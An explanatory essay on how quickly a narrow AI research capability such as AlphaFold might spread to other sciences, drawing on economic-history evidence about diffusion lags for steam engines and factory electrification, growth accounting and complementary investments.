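# How quickly a narrow AI research capability spreads into other scientific fields

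## The question, and what counts as a lag

Some AI systems can do research at or above expert level in one science without showing the same ability in others. The best-known example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional shape of proteins. How soon such a narrow capability becomes useful in other fields is partly a question about AI and partly an old question in economic history. Steam engines, electric motors and computers all had few uses at first and took years or decades to spread to the rest of the economy. Economists have measured some of those delays and modeled their causes.

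When does an AI system that excels at protein structure change materials science or ecology? The answer depends on what one expects to reach those fields and on which two dates one uses to measure the lag.

### What it is that spreads

An ecologist who studies how soil bacteria break down dead leaves can run the bacteria's enzyme sequences through the protein system the week it is released. This is plain reuse, which means applying the same system to a new problem. It can be almost instant, but it only works when the new problem's data is a kind the system accepts. A protein model takes in amino acid sequences, so it can't be reused this way on nickel alloys or counts of breeding birds.

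For the alloy, someone has to rebuild the method by reusing the general design of the neural network, finding a large body of data on alloys, choosing a measure of success and training again. (Transfer learning is a middle option, in which researchers adapt a model already trained for one task to a related one, usually with modest changes.) Rebuilding can be quick if the new field already has good data. Otherwise, somebody has to collect the data first, and the speed depends on the fieldwork or laboratory work.

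People and money can also move between fields. The team behind the protein system may work on materials next, or a funder impressed by the protein results may pay for an ecology project, even if no code is reused. The pace of these moves depends on hiring and grant-making, though from a distance they look like a capability spreading.

Someone who counts reuse may honestly report a delay of days, and someone who counts rebuilding may report years for the same system.

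### Three lags and one timeline

Three kinds of lag recur in the historical cases. The *transfer lag* is the time from a technology's first success in one field to its first working use in another. The *adoption lag* is the time from first availability to use by a stated share of potential users, such as half. The *productivity lag* is the time from invention or first use to a measurable rise in output per unit of input.

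Here is an invented history of a method that starts in protein chemistry and ends up in ecology.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | A laboratory publishes the method |
| 6 | First clear success, in protein chemistry |
| 9 | First working use in ecology, by a single group |
| 15 | A company sells a version that ordinary ecology laboratories can run |
| 20 | One ecology laboratory in ten uses it |
| 31 | Half of them use it |
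| 45 | Ecology yields measurably more results for the same money and labour |

The transfer lag is three years, or nine if counted from publication. The adoption lag is sixteen years from the commercial product to the halfway mark, or five if the threshold is one laboratory in ten. Counted from the first use in ecology, the lag to the halfway mark is twenty-two years. The productivity lag is forty-five years from the invention and thirty-six from the first use in ecology. The lag for this method can therefore be correctly reported as three years or forty-five, depending on the definition.

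The same problem arises with real histories. For computing, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, count from the end of the 1940s, when engineers already had the transistor and the fundamentals of system design, to the productivity surge some fifty years later. Crafts and Woltjer (2021), in *Growth accounting in economic history*, start with the microchip in 1959 and note that by the late 1980s, about thirty years later, computing's contribution to American growth was already very large by the standards of earlier technologies. Neither pair of dates is wrong. Estimates for steam differ too, even when the same economic historian is involved. Nicholas Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, put the lag after James Watt's engine at about 80 years, while his 2021 article with Woltjer gives nearly 100 years from Watt's patent to the peak effect.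 Edquist and Henrekson (2006), in *Technological Breakthroughs and Productivity Growth*, count from the original invention for steam, electricity and computing, and find a long lag for each. Counting from the invention is defensible, but it gives the longest lag.

Start dates are hardest to fix for technologies that begin crude, as most important ones do. In *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey write that the electronic computer clearly lacked the features of a general purpose technology in 1950 and clearly had them by 1990, but that every date in between is debatable.

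End dates are no easier to set, as two surveys of AI use compared by Baily and colleagues show. The US Census Bureau asked a representative sample of American firms whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services", and roughly 9% had. The consulting firm McKinsey asked a group heavy with large corporations whether they used AI in at least one business function, which could be marketing, and 72% did. AI had passed the halfway mark in McKinsey's survey but was far below it in the Census Bureau's.

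Baily and colleagues sorted conversations with Anthropic's model Claude by the occupation each task belongs to. Scientists' share was 6.4%, about seven times their share of employment, but tasks connected with scientific discovery made up only 0.9% of all conversations. So if a survey finds that half of ecologists use AI, much of that use might be for tasks like writing letters.

### Why each side waits for the other

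Economists call steam, electricity and computing general purpose technologies, which are technologies that keep improving, spread across many sectors and prompt further inventions in them. The term seems to come from Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, whose 1995 article "General Purpose Technologies: 'Engines of Growth'?" also gives the standard argument for why such technologies arrive late.

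In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, one sector makes the core technology and many others use it. A better semiconductor does nothing for a hospital until somebody designs a scanner around it, so each user sector has to invent its own applications, at its own expense. Better chips make it more worthwhile to design scanners, and more scanners make it more worthwhile to improve chips. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call this innovational complementarity, and it causes the delay.

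Suppose an improved chip would cost 8 million dollars to develop and would be worth 12 million, half to the chipmaker and half to the firms that use the chip. Society would gain 4 million overall, but the chipmaker would spend 8 million to get 6 million, so it declines. The user firms face a similar problem when they develop applications, because part of the value they create goes to the chipmaker as extra sales. Each side would do more if it could count on the other to do more, but neither knows much about the other's plans. The user sectors also depend on one another. An order from one gives the chipmaker a reason to improve the chip for all of them, but no sector counts that shared benefit when it decides whether to buy. As a result, innovation comes "too little, too late", in the words of the 1995 article.

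The ecology case fits this easily. Nobody trains an ecology model without a good dataset, and few people will spend years assembling one before a model exists that could use it.

To get much from a new technology, its users have to make *complementary investments* in skills, data, equipment, buildings or reorganisation. Machine learning in business gives a fairly clean measurement of how long this can take. Amazon was forecasting demand with a method called random forests in 2009, and Google brought machine learning into its search ranking in 2011. According to Baily and colleagues, other firms began to adopt it in earnest only around 2018. Random forests had been in the open literature since 2001, so secrecy cannot explain the gap. Baily and colleagues take their explanation from Bresnahan's later work: companies that were digital from the start could add machine learning to systems they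 already had, while others first had to reorganise their data and procedures.

Theorists then asked how this spending affects the economy in the meantime. *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, a 1994 paper by Elhanan Helpman and Manuel Trajtenberg, models each new general purpose technology as having two phases. Output grows slowly or even falls while resources go into developing complementary inputs, then growth picks up once enough of those inputs exist. Their 1996 paper, *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, uses the transistor as its case and models sectors adopting the technology one after another, which produces a series of these cycles before sustained growth begins. According to a related idea, the productivity J-curve, measured productivity dips and later recovers because the statistics miss much of the early investment.

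The delay has firmer support than the dip. Bekar and colleagues point out that only the first generation of these models made a slowdown inevitable, and their builders had designed them to produce one. In later models, a general purpose technology can raise growth without causing a slump or a surge. In all the versions, the technology needs complements.

A more awkward problem is that people assign technologies to this category in hindsight. *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure* (Cave, Waterson and Battisti, 2023) observes that such a technology tends to look narrow and specialised at first, and that its origins in a single sector may distort how it develops. Many technologies that look narrow at first stay narrow. Bekar and colleagues mention hydrogen fuel cells, which had many of the right characteristics but never became efficient enough to spread. The measured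 lags all come from technologies that did spread, so they show how long success took but not how likely it was. Cave and colleagues also warn against inferring causes from the order of past events.

### Light bulb, dynamo, microscope

AlphaFold is a research tool, but most of the historical data on how quickly technologies spread covers tools used in production. Baily and colleagues distinguish the two by asking how a technology affects productivity growth once everyone has it.

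A light bulb raises output per hour as workplaces install it, because people see better and have fewer accidents. Once every workplace has one, output per hour stays at its new level and its growth rate returns to what it was. A dynamo, which turns mechanical motion into electricity, keeps prompting further changes, such as new factory layouts and new products, each of which raises output per hour in the same way. They use the dynamo to represent general purpose technologies, and the microscope to represent what they call an *invention of a method of invention*, a new way of making discoveries that raises the output of research and, through it, the supply of everything that research leads to.

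The phrase "method of invention" goes back to the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead in 1925, and the economist Zvi Griliches had the same idea in mind when he wrote about hybrid corn in 1957. Baily and colleagues apply it to anything that makes research more efficient at observing, analysing, communicating or organising. Their examples, which they describe as a matter of judgement, include the telescope (1608), General Electric's corporate laboratory (1900) and the DNA sequencer (1973). A technology can be both a method of invention (a "microscope") and a widely adopted production technology (a "dynamo"). Printing and the computer count as both, and Baily and colleagues argue that generative AI, which produces text, images or code, does too. They find it harder to make the case that AI is a dynamo, since few firms outside the large corporations had adopted it.

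There is reason to expect a research instrument such as the microscope to spread faster than a technology such as the dynamo. A laboratory seldom has to rebuild its premises to use a new instrument. The potential users are also comparatively few, read the same journals, and gain by adopting early. These factors should shorten the transfer and adoption lags.

The productivity lag may well be longer, though. A dynamo raises the output of the factory that installs it, but a discovery raises output per hour only after it has become a product and a firm has decided to invest in making it. A research tool also speeds up only part of research. Baily and colleagues divide a project into conceiving, planning, collecting data, analysing and publishing. If analysis takes a fifth of the time and a new tool makes it instantaneous, the project gets only a fifth shorter. The steps the tool doesn't speed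 up, called *bottleneck tasks*, limit how much time it can save.

Research output is also hard to measure, because a discovery has no market price. Baily and colleagues cited a 2024 study by Aidan Toner-Rodgers in early versions of their paper, which reported that AI had greatly accelerated the discovery of new materials. They stopped relying on it after his institution and prominent researchers questioned whether the work was genuine. In September 2025 they were still calling for credible evidence on how generative AI affects research efficiency.

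### The growth-accounting formula

The standard way to measure a production technology's effect on productivity starts from *total factor productivity*, the part of output growth that growth in measured labour and capital does not explain. Suppose output per hour and capital per hour both grow by 3% a year. If capital earns a third of national income, economists attribute 1 percentage point of the output growth to capital (a third of 3%). The other 2 points are total factor productivity. The economist Moses Abramovitz called this remainder "some sort of measure of our ignorance". It includes better technology, but also economies of scale, better allocation of resources and measurement error.

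To find the share of growth due to one technology, Crafts splits that technology's capital, and the sector that produces it, from the rest of the economy:

$$\text{contribution} = s_K \times g_{K/L} + \mu \times g_A$$

In the first term, $s_K$ is the share of national income that goes to the owners of the new capital, and $g_{K/L}$ is the growth of that capital per hour worked (or per worker, where historians lack figures for hours). In the second term, $\mu$ is the gross output of the sector that makes the technology, as a share of GDP, and $g_A$ is the growth of that sector's total factor productivity. The first term measures the contribution from using more of the new equipment, and the second measures the contribution from making the equipment cheaper or better.

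British railways between 1850 and 1870 are an example, with the railway industry as the producing sector. In Crafts's figures, railway profits were 2.1% of GDP and railway capital per worker grew by 5.9% a year, which gives 0.021 × 5.9 = 0.12 percentage points. Railway output was 4.0% of GDP and the industry's total factor productivity grew by 3.5% a year, which gives 0.040 × 3.5 = 0.14 percentage points. Adding the two, railways contributed 0.26 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker.

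Part of the productivity lag comes from this multiplication of income share by growth rate. If a technology's capital earns 0.1% of national income and grows by 30% a year, it adds only 0.03 percentage points to annual growth, too little to notice in the statistics. Ten years at that rate multiplies the capital nearly fourteenfold. If its share of income rises in step, the same 30% growth then contributes about 0.4 points a year, which is large enough to register.

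Crafts cautions that the result is an after-the-fact tally and does not show how much slower growth would have been without the technology. Without railways, some of the money would have gone into other kinds of capital, and estimating how much would take a far more elaborate model. The formula also leaves out spillovers, which are gains in other sectors that the technology's makers are not paid for. Crafts and Woltjer note that economists have no agreed method for measuring these.

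The omission may be tolerable for railways, but it makes the formula nearly useless for a research tool such as the microscope, whose value lies almost entirely in what other people do with the findings. Microscopes have always been a tiny share of the capital stock, and their makers a tiny share of GDP, so the formula would put their contribution to growth at roughly zero.

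## How steam power spread beyond mine pumps

Steam engines, unlike microscopes, eventually made up enough of the capital stock for economists to detect their contribution through growth accounting, but this took more than a century. The first practical engines could only pump water, and most later uses became possible only after someone designed a different engine.

### From pumps to mills, railways and ships

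Thomas Newcomen's engine, from the early 1710s, ran on air pressure. Steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and the air outside pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. The piston pulled down one end of a rocking beam, and the other end lifted the rod of a mine pump. Nuvolari, Verspagen and von Tunzelmann (2011), in *The early diffusion of the steam engine in Britain, 1700–1800*, think it highly likely that the first of these engines was built at a Cornish tin mine in 1710. Newcomen engines moved too irregularly to turn machinery directly.

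Ironmasters still found a use for it. They relied on water wheels to blow air into their blast furnaces, and the wheels failed in dry weather. From 1743, ironworks in Shropshire used Newcomen engines to help keep the wheels turning during droughts. This is about as close as early steam power came to plain reuse, and it still happened 33 years after the first mine engine.

James Watt patented a more economical engine in 1769. Newcomen's design heated and cooled the cylinder at every stroke. Watt kept the cylinder hot by condensing the steam in a separate vessel. The first Watt engine ran successfully in 1775, and mill owners began writing to his business partner, Matthew Boulton, almost at once. A history of the firm published by The Hopkin Thomas Project describes a June 1775 letter from Samuel Rowe of Macclesfield, who wanted a "steam-wheel" for a silk mill that horses were turning. Boulton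 replied that he had such an engine but could not yet be precise about it. The next year the firm advised a Sheffield business to raise water with an ordinary engine and use the water to drive its machinery.

There was demand for rotary steam engines years before they were available. James Pickard patented the combination of crank and flywheel in 1780, which forced Watt to devise a different gear for turning a shaft. Edward Baines wrote in *Edward Baines on the Development of the Steam Engine* (1835) that steam engines were used almost entirely for pumping mines until 1782, when Boulton and Watt installed their first rotary engine at the Bradley ironworks. Richard Arkwright's Manchester cotton mill had an engine of the older atmospheric type in 1783, and Boulton and Watt supplied their first cotton-mill engine in 1785.

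| Use | First working use | Years after the first mine engine (1710) | Years after the first Watt engine (1775) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping water wheels at ironworks | 1743 | 33 | – |
| Turning machinery directly | 1782 | 72 | 7 |
| Cotton mills | 1783 | 73 | 8 |
| Railways | 1830 | 120 | 55 |
| Atlantic shipping | 1838 | 128 | 63 |

The last two dates, from Crafts, are for the first major railway, between Liverpool and Manchester, and the first continuous Atlantic crossing under steam. Small locomotives and river steamboats had been running since the first decade of the nineteenth century, so a stricter reading of "first working use" would shorten both lags by 25 to 30 years. The seven-year lag for rotary motion makes the spread look faster than any other figure in the table does, but it depends on treating Watt's engine as a new technology when it was a redesign of a machine already 65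 years old.

### What steam added to British productivity

The 2004 version of Crafts's steam study covers Britain from 1760 to 1910 and applies the growth-accounting formula separately to stationary engines, railways and steamships.

For stationary engines Crafts had to infer technical progress from the falling cost of power. In 1870 one horsepower cost £7.9 a year, in the prices of 1900, and in 1910 it cost £4.0. Multiplying the saving of £3.9 by the 9.66 million horsepower in use gives £37.7 million, or 1.84% of GDP. Spread over forty years, that is about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year. The full results, in percentage points a year of growth in output per worker, are these:

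| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Steam contributed almost nothing to British productivity before 1830, by which time the classic period of the industrial revolution was over. Crafts's estimate for 1800–1830 rests on thin data and assumes that the only technical progress in those years came from engines in Cornwall. The assumption has little effect on the result because income from steam engines was only about 0.4% of national income at the time. Crafts noted in the 2003 draft that no plausible rate of progress would change the main conclusions. In an older calculation, the economic historian Nick von Tunzelmann similarly estimated that British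 national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1% lower without Watt's engine.

Steam's contribution to productivity growth peaked in 1850–1870, 81 to 101 years after Watt's patent. This fits both lags Crafts has given, about 80 years and about 100. The lag is about 140 to 160 years if counted from Newcomen's engine.

Railways account for well over half of that peak. They made their largest contribution 20 to 40 years after the first major line opened, while stationary engines, the direct descendants of the mine pump, did not make theirs until after 1870. Much of steam's century-long delay occurred because railways did not yet exist.

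### Why cheap steam power came late

A Newcomen engine burned about 30 pounds of coal to deliver one horsepower for an hour. In Crafts's figures Watt's engine cut this to 12.5 pounds, high-pressure engines to 5 pounds by the middle of the nineteenth century, and very high pressure to 2 pounds early in the twentieth. (The Science Museum Group's *Rotative Steam Engine by Boulton and Watt, 1788* credits Watt with a larger saving, to under a third of Newcomen's consumption.)

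Coal mines could tolerate the Newcomen engine's waste of fuel because coal was cheap there. Elsewhere, the cost of fuel determined who could use steam power. Nuvolari and colleagues compared British counties between 1775 and 1800, controlling for industry, population and coal output. About six fewer Newcomen engines were installed in a county with expensive coal than in a similar county with cheap coal, but the difference was only three or four for Watt engines. Watt engines also reached the south-east of England, where there were hardly any Newcomen engines.

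The same study estimates that Watt engines also spread faster, taking an average of 18 years to go from 10% to 90% of their eventual number in a county, compared with 68 years for Newcomen engines. I would not rely heavily on the 18-year figure, because the data stop in 1800 and the "eventual number" is often a projection. For Lancashire, the fitted curve levels off at nearly 700 Watt engines, but the county had only 74 by 1800.

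Water power also slowed the spread of steam. A mill on a good stream already had cheap power, and steam did not get much cheaper for decades. In a Lancashire textile mill, one horsepower of steam cost £20.4 a year in both 1800 and 1830. Steam did not match water power in Britain until 1830, when each supplied 165,000 horsepower. If the threshold for adoption is half of all mechanical power, the lag is about 120 years from the first engine, or 61 from Watt's patent. In 1870, mining and cotton still used almost half of all steam power, and farming used practically none.

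*Gaining Steam* (Hornbeck, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) traces American flour and lumber mills through the censuses of 1850 to 1880 to explain why they stayed with water for so long. New mills were four times as likely to use steam as existing water mills were, and only 2% of the mills active in 1880 had existed in 1850. The change was still slow because a steam engine carried high fixed costs however small the mill, so many small newcomers also chose water. Once they had paid for dams and wheels, they were reluctant to scrap them. Hornbeck and colleagues put the cost of switching at roughly two months' revenue. In their simulations, a new technology with low fixed costs spreads rapidly even when switching to it costs just as much.

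High-pressure steam finally allowed steam power to spread widely, although the idea was old by then. Richard Trevithick built high-pressure engines without condensers around 1800. They were compact and cheap to install, but Nuvolari, in *The theory and practice of steam engineering in Britain and France, 1800-1850*, reports that they burned about 25% more coal than Watt's. Arthur Woolf and other engineers in Cornwall, where coal was very expensive, developed high-pressure engines that saved fuel. Lancashire's mill owners did not adopt these engines because their coal was cheap, the new engines cost more to install, and spinning needed dependable power.

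According to Crafts, high-pressure steam began to pay in textile mills only after the invention of the Lancashire boiler in the early 1840s. Engineers put much more effort into it after 1850, when the theory of heat explained why it worked. The annual cost of a horsepower fell to £13.4 in 1850, £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910.

Ships depended on fuel economy even more than mills did, because every ton of coal on board displaced a ton of cargo. Early steamships burned 10 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour. Higher steam pressure halved that by the early 1850s, and commercial steamships became practical. In 1870, steam voyages longer than about 3,500 miles were still unprofitable. By the 1890s, with better engines and lighter steel hulls, steamers could profitably sail from Britain to California.

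### What the engine needed around it

Skilled builders were the first of the complementary investments. Between 1710 and 1733, while a patent still covered the Newcomen engine, a small group of engineers learned to build it and took the skill from one mining district to another. One of them, Henry Beighton, drew up a table of the right proportions for its parts. Construction rose from about four engines a year under the patent to eleven a year in the four decades after it expired. Historians often attribute the slow start to the royalties, which could reach £350 a year. The supply of builders was also growing over the same period, so the effects of royalties and builder supply can't be separated using these figures.

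The supply of cast-iron cylinders was a narrower constraint. Nuvolari and colleagues count only four British ironworks that could supply them as late as the early 1780s. One of these, the Carron works in Scotland, had a machine for boring cylinders, and the opening of the works in 1760 probably explains why Scottish counties took up steam so quickly afterwards. According to Spartacus Educational's *Rotary Steam Engine*, Watt relied on a more accurate boring machine that the ironmaster John Wilkinson developed.

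Buyers also had to learn about steam engines. Boulton and Watt gave customers booklets on erecting and running their engines, and established the horsepower as a standard unit. A cotton spinner who knew that one horsepower drove about 100 spindles could now work out what size of engine to order and whether it would be better than a water wheel.

Coal transport mattered less as engines improved, because an engine that burned half as much coal could run economically further from the mines. Canals had already helped Birmingham and Manchester grow into industrial centres before the railways arrived. Factory locations changed last. Steam let mills move from suitable rivers to towns, near workers and customers, but moving made sense only once steam power was cheap and steady. *A General Purpose Technology at Work* (Rosenberg and Trajtenberg, 2001) links the Corliss engine, an efficient design with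 improved valves, to the large move of American industry from the countryside to the cities. Britain got its first Corliss engine in 1861.

Of these, boilermaking probably delayed the rest the longest. High-pressure engines needed boilers that could reliably contain the steam, and without those engines there was little to gain from relocating a factory or planning a steamer route to Asia.

### The gains that growth accounting leaves out

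The main doubt about these estimates is that they may miss spillovers. If steam led cotton manufacturers to invent better machines, or let firms gain from clustering in cities, the formula would count those gains under cotton or the economy at large. Steam's contribution might then be bigger, and have begun earlier, than the table shows.

Crafts replies that spillovers before 1850 were negligible. Von Tunzelmann had examined the major advances in textile machinery and found that inventors originally developed all of them for other sources of power. Railways seem to have had little effect on where industry settled, because canals had already shaped its location. Crafts allows that spillovers after 1850 may have been much larger, partly because of the Corliss engine, but including them would only strengthen the finding that steam's effect came late.

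The earlier paper *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) estimates an upper limit on the missing part of steam's contribution to growth. Total factor productivity in cotton grew by about 2% a year between 1830 and 1860, and cotton's output was about a tenth of GDP. Crediting steam with all of that productivity growth would add 0.2 percentage points a year to its contribution. A similar calculation for cotton, wool and iron together over 1780–1860 gives 0.22 percentage points.

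Crafts treats these numbers as small, which is right for his comparison with computers, but they are large relative to steam's own contribution. The paper's direct estimate for 1830–1860 is 0.26 points, and adding the ceiling would nearly double it. For 1800–1830, the direct estimate is about 0.01 points, and the ceiling is far larger. The case for a late effect therefore rests on von Tunzelmann's history of textile inventions, and the arithmetic adds little. The ceiling also excludes industries other than those three, including coal mining, where steam pumps had been used the longest.

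Another objection is that the estimates are too high, because the money spent on steam would otherwise have gone into other capital. The economic historian Robert Fogel therefore counted only technical progress as a technology's contribution. His rule cuts Crafts's total for 1850–1870 from 0.41 to 0.21 points a year. The contribution is still highest in that period, compared with 0.04 points in the two decades before and 0.16 in the four decades after.

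## How electricity came to raise factory productivity

Around 1900, steam engines supplied about 80% of the power that drove machinery in American factories, and electric motors about 5%. By 1929 the proportions had almost reversed. Replacing steam engines with electric motors raised productivity only a little. The larger gains came when manufacturers rearranged their buildings and machines in ways that had been impractical with steam, and few did so before the 1920s.

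The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous among economists. In *Computer and Dynamo* (1989) and a short 1990 article, "The Dynamo and the Computer", he used it to explain why computers had so far done little for measured productivity. According to History News Network's retelling of the 1990 article, light bulbs were on sale by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. The New York date is slightly early, since Thomas Edison's Pearl Street station began commercial operation on 4 September 1882, according to Invention & Technology.

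The first transfer, from lighting to factory machinery, was very quick. In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) dates the first factory motor to 1883, a year after Edison began selling current. Most motors then had less than one horsepower. Frank Sprague, who had worked for Edison, introduced reliable larger ones in 1885, so the transfer lag is three years if "first working use" requires a motor of that kind. Edison's company was eager to help because its generators powered lamps at night but were little used during the day.

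### From one shaft to a motor on every machine

In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned iron or steel line shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from the line shafts to shorter countershafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole network turned all day, even when few machines were in use. Friction in the shafting used up between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power, and a broken shaft could stop an entire room.

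Manufacturers first used electricity by replacing the steam engine with a motor that turned the same shafts, leaving the rest of the factory unchanged. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. The change required only a motor and a supply of current, but the savings depended on the size of the factory. Devine, in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, cites an 1891 comparison by the engineer Louis Bell. A steam engine of 5 to 10 horsepower burned 7 to 10 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, while one of 500 to 1,000 horsepower could run on 1.5 pounds. A small workshop therefore gained by buying current from a station with a large engine. A large mill already had such an engine, so it gained little unless it could get cheap electricity from distant water power.

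*Group drive* came next. In 1891 the engineer H. C. Spaulding urged manufacturers to sort their machines into groups and give each group a short shaft with its own motor. General Electric did this at its Schenectady works, where 43 motors served perhaps 40 shops. A manager could now stop one department while the others ran. Coal use typically fell by 20 to 25%, and many insurers lowered their premiums because belts no longer ran through holes in the floors that could let fire spread. Group drive also allowed new building layouts. The Keating Wheel Company's 1897 factory had shops in six wings at right angles to the main building, and driving their machines from one central shaft would have been very troublesome. However, the owner had to buy more motors and wiring and work out which machines to group together.

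With *unit drive*, each machine got its own motor and the shafts disappeared. Manufacturers could place machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead, build lighter roofs and let in more daylight. A breakdown stopped only one machine. In 1901 the engineering professor F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that output had often risen by 20 to 30%, or more, with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These reports came from early users at engineering meetings, so they probably overstate the gains.

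Unit drive was expensive to install because each machine needed its own motor, large enough for that machine's peak load. A motor shared by a group only had to meet the group's average load plus a margin, since the machines rarely all ran at full power together. The total motor capacity for unit drive was often five to seven times as large as for group drive. As late as 1926, a General Electric engineer thought it hard to say which method was better without knowing all the conditions in the plant.

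Early salesmen of electric drive promised lower coal bills, which turned out to be the least important benefit. Devine estimates that driving the machinery made up less than a tenth of total production cost, and probably nearer a twentieth, so even free power would have cut that cost by only about 5%. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power as shafts and belts.

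### When motors took over and when productivity rose

The table shows the motors' share of the horsepower that drove factory machinery, alongside two productivity indexes by the economist John Kendrick. All figures are as Devine reports them.

| Year | Electric share of factory drive | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | 127 | 78 |
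| 1899 | 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Electric motors passed half of factory horsepower between 1909 and 1919. A straight line between the two censuses puts the crossing at about 1918, an adoption lag of 35 years from the first factory motor. Unit drive needs several times as much horsepower for the same machines, so some of the rise from 53% to 78% in the 1920s must reflect extra motor capacity on machines that were already electric.

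Between 1899 and 1919, electricity's share of factory power rose from a twentieth to over half, but output per unit of capital fell by 30% and output per hour grew by only about 1.2% a year. Over the next ten years, output per hour rose by 72% and output per unit of capital by 52%. If electrification caused this surge, factories must have changed how they used motors, not just how many they had.

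David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, make this break the centre of their account. Their headline is that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for some three decades and then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, repeat it. The more exact figures come from three different series, and the number 5.1 occurs in two of them with different meanings:

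| Measure | Before | 1919–1929 |
|---|---|---|
| Total factor productivity, counting capital and labour | 0.7% a year (1889–1909) | 5.3% a year |
| Total factor productivity, also counting purchased energy | the 1909–1919 rate | about 5.1 percentage points higher |
| Output per hour worked | 1.5% a year (1899–1914) | 5.1% a year |

Purchased energy matters here because many factories were shutting down their own engines and buying electricity instead. A series that counts only capital and labour leaves out the new electricity bill, so removing the engine makes the factory look more efficient than it is. The second series avoids that error and still shows a very large jump. In the first series, growth fell back to about 2% a year between 1929 and 1937, so the exceptional pace lasted only a decade, although the Depression makes the later figure hard to interpret.

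The acceleration was also broad, occurring in 13 of 14 major groups of manufacturing industries. The exception, transport equipment, had already grown unusually fast in the previous decade. Capital per unit of output fell in 15 of 17 groups. David and Wright take this as a sign of a common cause, since separate inventions in separate industries would have produced large gains in a few industries and little change in many others.

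David also compared the acceleration of productivity growth in each industry with the growth of its secondary motors. These motors run on purchased current or on current from the factory's own generators, and they serve as a rough proxy for unit drive. His 1990 article reported that their growth statistically accounted for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity growth. David and Wright likewise find that output per unit of capital rose more in industries that electrified more, and that the correlation strengthened during the 1920s. Neither result rules out the possibility that well-run, fast-growing industries bought more motors but would have done well anyway.

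### Why a mill owner would wait

Manufacturers took a long time to adopt unit drive, even though it could raise output by a fifth. A sensible owner could understand the benefits and still put off rebuilding, as an invented example shows.

Suppose that in 1905 the owner of a sound steam-driven mill sells $100,000 of cloth a year and spends half of that on cotton. With a new mill built around unit drive, the same workforce would make 20% more cloth. The extra cloth would sell for $20,000 and require $10,000 of cotton, so the owner would make $10,000 more a year before paying for the mill. The new mill costs $150,000, the interest rate is 6%, and either mill will last indefinitely with ordinary upkeep.

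A gain of $10,000 a year for ever is worth about $167,000 today at 6%. Rebuilding at once would leave the owner about $17,000 ahead, so it is a good investment. But suppose also that electric mills are getting 3% cheaper every year, as motors improve and builders learn. Then building this year instead of next year brings in $10,000 of extra profit and costs $13,500, made up of $9,000 in interest on the $150,000 and the $4,500 by which the price would have fallen. The owner should wait. In general, if $g$ is the yearly gain, $K$ the current price of the new mill, $r$ the interest rate and $d$ the yearly rate at which the price falls, rebuilding makes sense once

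$$g \ge (r + d) \times K$$

Here that happens after ten years, when the mill costs about $110,600. Rebuilding then is worth about $31,000 in today's money, nearly twice as much as rebuilding immediately.

A newcomer with an empty site has to buy a mill either way. If a mill with line shafts costs $140,000, an electric one costs only $10,000 more. Each year, that extra spending adds $600 in interest and earns $10,000, so the newcomer chooses electricity at once. So does an owner whose old mill has burned down or worn out. An established owner also switches sooner if the old mill needs costly repairs, or if orders are growing so fast that the firm needs a second building anyway.

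Consistent with this, Devine found that few manufacturers were willing to write off equipment early, and that electric utilities had more success with firms that were building new plants. David and Wright also argue that adoption was slow before the 1920s largely because replacing plants that still worked was unprofitable. American flour and lumber millers had similarly kept their water wheels. On this account, the speed of electrification depended heavily on how fast industry was building new plants. The 1920s were a favourable time to invest in them, and makers of vehicles, electrical equipment and refined petroleum had been increasing production by around 10% a year since the start of the century.

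The example leaves out uncertainty, which would usually lengthen the wait. An owner in 1905 could not be sure whether the 20% was real, whether direct or alternating current would become standard, or whether the local utility would still be in business in five years.

### What had to be ready before unit drive could spread

The falling price in the example represents many investments made by other people. The dates below are approximate because nobody collected full statistics on how factories distributed power. Devine had to infer the spread of unit drive from engineering debates, machine designs and the growth of utilities.

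| Complementary investment | Early example | In wide use | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power from utilities instead of a factory's own generators | 1882 | 1914–1917 | 32–35 |
| Steam turbines in power stations | 1900 | about 1917 | 17 |
| Machines designed to carry their own motors | about 1904 | after the First World War | 15 or more |
| Plants laid out for unit drive, often on one floor | shortly before 1900 | 1920s | 20–30 |
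| New ways of hiring and managing workers | 1914 | 1920s | about 10 |

Cheap power from a grid took longest. In 1909, factories still generated the current for 64% of their motor capacity, but ten years later they bought the current for 57% of it. Alternating current made it economical to send power over long distances, and steam turbines made large stations much cheaper to run than small ones. But a large station needed many customers, and customers wanted low rates before they would commit. Companies such as Samuel Insull's in Chicago dealt with this by merging small utilities and their markets into one system. State-regulated regional monopolies, which began in 1907, also helped by freeing most utilities from town governments and making regional networks easier to finance. According to David and Wright, electrification gained real momentum only after 1914–1917, when the utilities' rates,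 adjusted for inflation, fell substantially.

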